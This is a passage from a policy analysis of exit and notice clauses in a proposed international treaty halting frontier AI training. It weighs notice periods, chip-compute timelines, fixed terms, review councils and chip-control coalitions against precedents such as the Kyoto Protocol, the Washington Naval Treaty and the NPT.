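The trigger might also affect the parties unequally. A finding would pause a particular model, most likely one from the leading country, and a rival could use the pause to catch up. The leading country would therefore have the strongest reason to leave. It would also have reason to give notice before an expected finding, so that the notice period was already running. Canada timed its exit from the Kyoto Protocol similarly, leaving just before the target period ended.

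On the other hand, a finding of unacceptable risk is new evidence of danger. In the example above, it would raise p and make leaving less attractive. The size of this effect would depend on whether governments believed the test. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI evaluations as immature and cite Luca Righetti's point that a model can pass a test for a dangerous ability without being dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would be hard to dispute, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A government that distrusted the test might dispute the finding and continue training, which would be a breach rather than an exit.

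The MIRI draft has less of this problem because it would impose most of its burdens from the start. Developers would have to stop training at the scale of GPT-4 immediately, and the book's version gives states 120 days to move their large chip clusters into declared facilities. A few years without a withdrawal from such a treaty would be more informative, though ten party-years would still be very few.

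### A year's notice and the speed of AI development

A 12-month notice period is at the long end of the usual range for treaties, but it is also longer than the American lead over China in AI, which Finke puts at around 7 months. If China trained for a year while the United States did not, China could take the lead.

If the departing state obeys the rules until its exit takes effect, a year's notice gives the other side time to prepare. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data center build so far took around 4 months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. If the departing state cheats, the notice period doesn't protect the other side. The next table shows how quickly different numbers of chips could complete a training run. It uses the H100, an Nvidia AI chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second, and assumes each chip runs at half that speed.

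| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

A US executive order under President Biden required developers to report training runs above the higher level, 10^26 FLOP. A state with 100,000 working chips could complete about 15 runs of that size within a year's notice. Removing the chips therefore matters more than the length of the notice period. The MIRI draft requires their removal during the 12 months, but its withdrawal article sets no earlier deadline, so a state might keep most of them until near the end. A better rule would require the clusters to be shut down when the state gives notice.

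Finke recommends a notice period of only 4 months because a non-member might obtain enough chips to train at the limit, and members may need to respond before it finishes building a data center. With a year's notice, members that obeyed the rules might remain bound for eight months after the outsider was ready. The short period makes sense if the coalition can't stop outsiders from getting chips, but the argument for a longer one is stronger if it can.

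Exits are often temporary, but rejoining a training halt would undo less of the damage than rejoining most other treaties. In 2021, the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement after 107 days outside it. In that time, 100,000 H100 chips could complete four training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A returning state could surrender the chips, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy of the resulting models, and its researchers would still know the methods they had learned.

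South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991, and inspectors then checked its records against its stock of enriched uranium. If a state left a halt on AI training and later rejoined, inspectors could not account for copies of its software in the same way. Its return would still be useful because it would stop the state's further training, unless the state had already built a system it could not control. The remaining parties might also have resumed training by then, in which case several states would have to reverse course together.

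### Could better terms reduce the risk?

There is little evidence that longer notice prevents exit. Peacock and colleagues linked it to more signatures of environmental agreements but did not measure withdrawal. A notice period can help when a new government takes office before it ends, as in Hungary and The Gambia. But if a treaty required 12 months' notice, an American president could complete an exit by giving notice in the first three years of a four-year term. The Paris Agreement's waiting period helped delay Trump's first exit until the end of his term, but his second took only a year.

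**Fixed terms.** An end date gives a dissatisfied party less reason to withdraw, but it also lets a party end the halt by refusing to renew it. If each party has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing each year, a two-party agreement with no end date has about a 10 percent chance of losing a member in its second five years. A five-year agreement would be less likely to hold through that period unless its parties were at least 90 percent likely to renew it or agree on what should follow. Finke adds that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare, and that lobbyists could concentrate on the renewal decision.

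The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful precedent because it limited the size and guns of warships that its five parties had not yet built. No party could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time for the earliest possible exit, and the treaty then ended for all five. Finke considers the treaty a relative success and would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outsider could develop frontier AI. Barring early exit kept every party in the treaty for more than 13 years, but it didn't secure full compliance. Finke notes that several parties had violated the treaty in spirit or outright before Japan gave notice.

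**Review.** The MIRI draft calls for a review conference every three years. Reviews could let a dissatisfied state seek changes before it leaves, but many parties to the Energy Charter Treaty had left or given notice before the others adopted a modernized text. AI limits would also need to be revised much more often. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability, so the computing threshold has to fall to have the same effect. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise it "every couple of months".

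Lower thresholds would make compliance more burdensome, and the two related drafts differ on who could impose them. In the book's version, a 15-member council decides most matters by majority vote, so it could outvote the United States or China. Scher and colleagues give decisions to a council that initially consists of those two countries and acts by consensus. Their version fits the evidence on exit better, since binding majority votes roughly double the odds that a state leaves an international organization. However, it also lets either country block a change that the other considers urgent.

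Inspections may increase formal withdrawals, as the North Korean case suggests. They can still be worthwhile, because without them a state may remain in the treaty and secretly violate it for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program. An open withdrawal from a halt would at least warn the other parties.

The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also provides for short-notice inspections, whistleblower protection and independent checks by the United States and China. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which helps inspectors, but research on better algorithms is much easier to hide. Scholefield and colleagues add that chip-monitoring devices need further research and that states may have to modify or retire chips already in use.

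**A coalition that controls chips.** MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies acted together, almost no outsider could produce modern AI hardware. MIRI also proposes giving members access to shared computing. The World Trade Organization's record suggests that such a benefit could help keep members in, since no country left in the first thirty years, when leaving would have meant losing its trading benefits.

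A coalition like this could contain a small country that left. But the states most likely to leave are the rivals themselves, and they would already have the chips. If China left, the others could deny it new hardware, but it is developing its own supply chain. If the United States left, it would take most of the world's chip designers with it. The threat of military action is also less credible against a nuclear power. MIRI concedes that if one state rushed to build superintelligence and the others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

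Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Parties could also build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses, or place important data centers in third countries that could seize them. These measures would directly limit a pivotal party's ability to race, but that party would have to trust a rival with some of its most valuable infrastructure before the halt began. No treaty described so far has tested anything comparable. The nearest parallel is the sunset clause in investment treaties, which keeps a state bound by its duties after it leaves, and it did not stop a wave of exits from the Energy Charter Treaty.

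Strict exit terms could also keep the most important states from joining. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice and doesn't let a member leave during a war. No nuclear-armed state has signed it, but these states object to disarmament itself, so the exit terms may have made no difference. In an AI halt, though, a government willing to stop training might still refuse to join if leaving later would require it to disable its chips.

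Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement if it leaves them too little freedom. Suppose that under ordinary exit terms, each of two parties has a 1 percent yearly chance of leaving and a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret program. The halt would then have a 26 percent chance of failing within ten years. If stricter exit terms cut the yearly chance of leaving to 0.5 percent but raised the chance of secret breach to 1.5 percent, the chance of failure would rise to 33 percent. No study has measured how exit terms affect secret breach, so negotiators could not tell in advance whether stricter terms would help. They would have more reason to accept such terms if inspections were good enough to make a secret program difficult.
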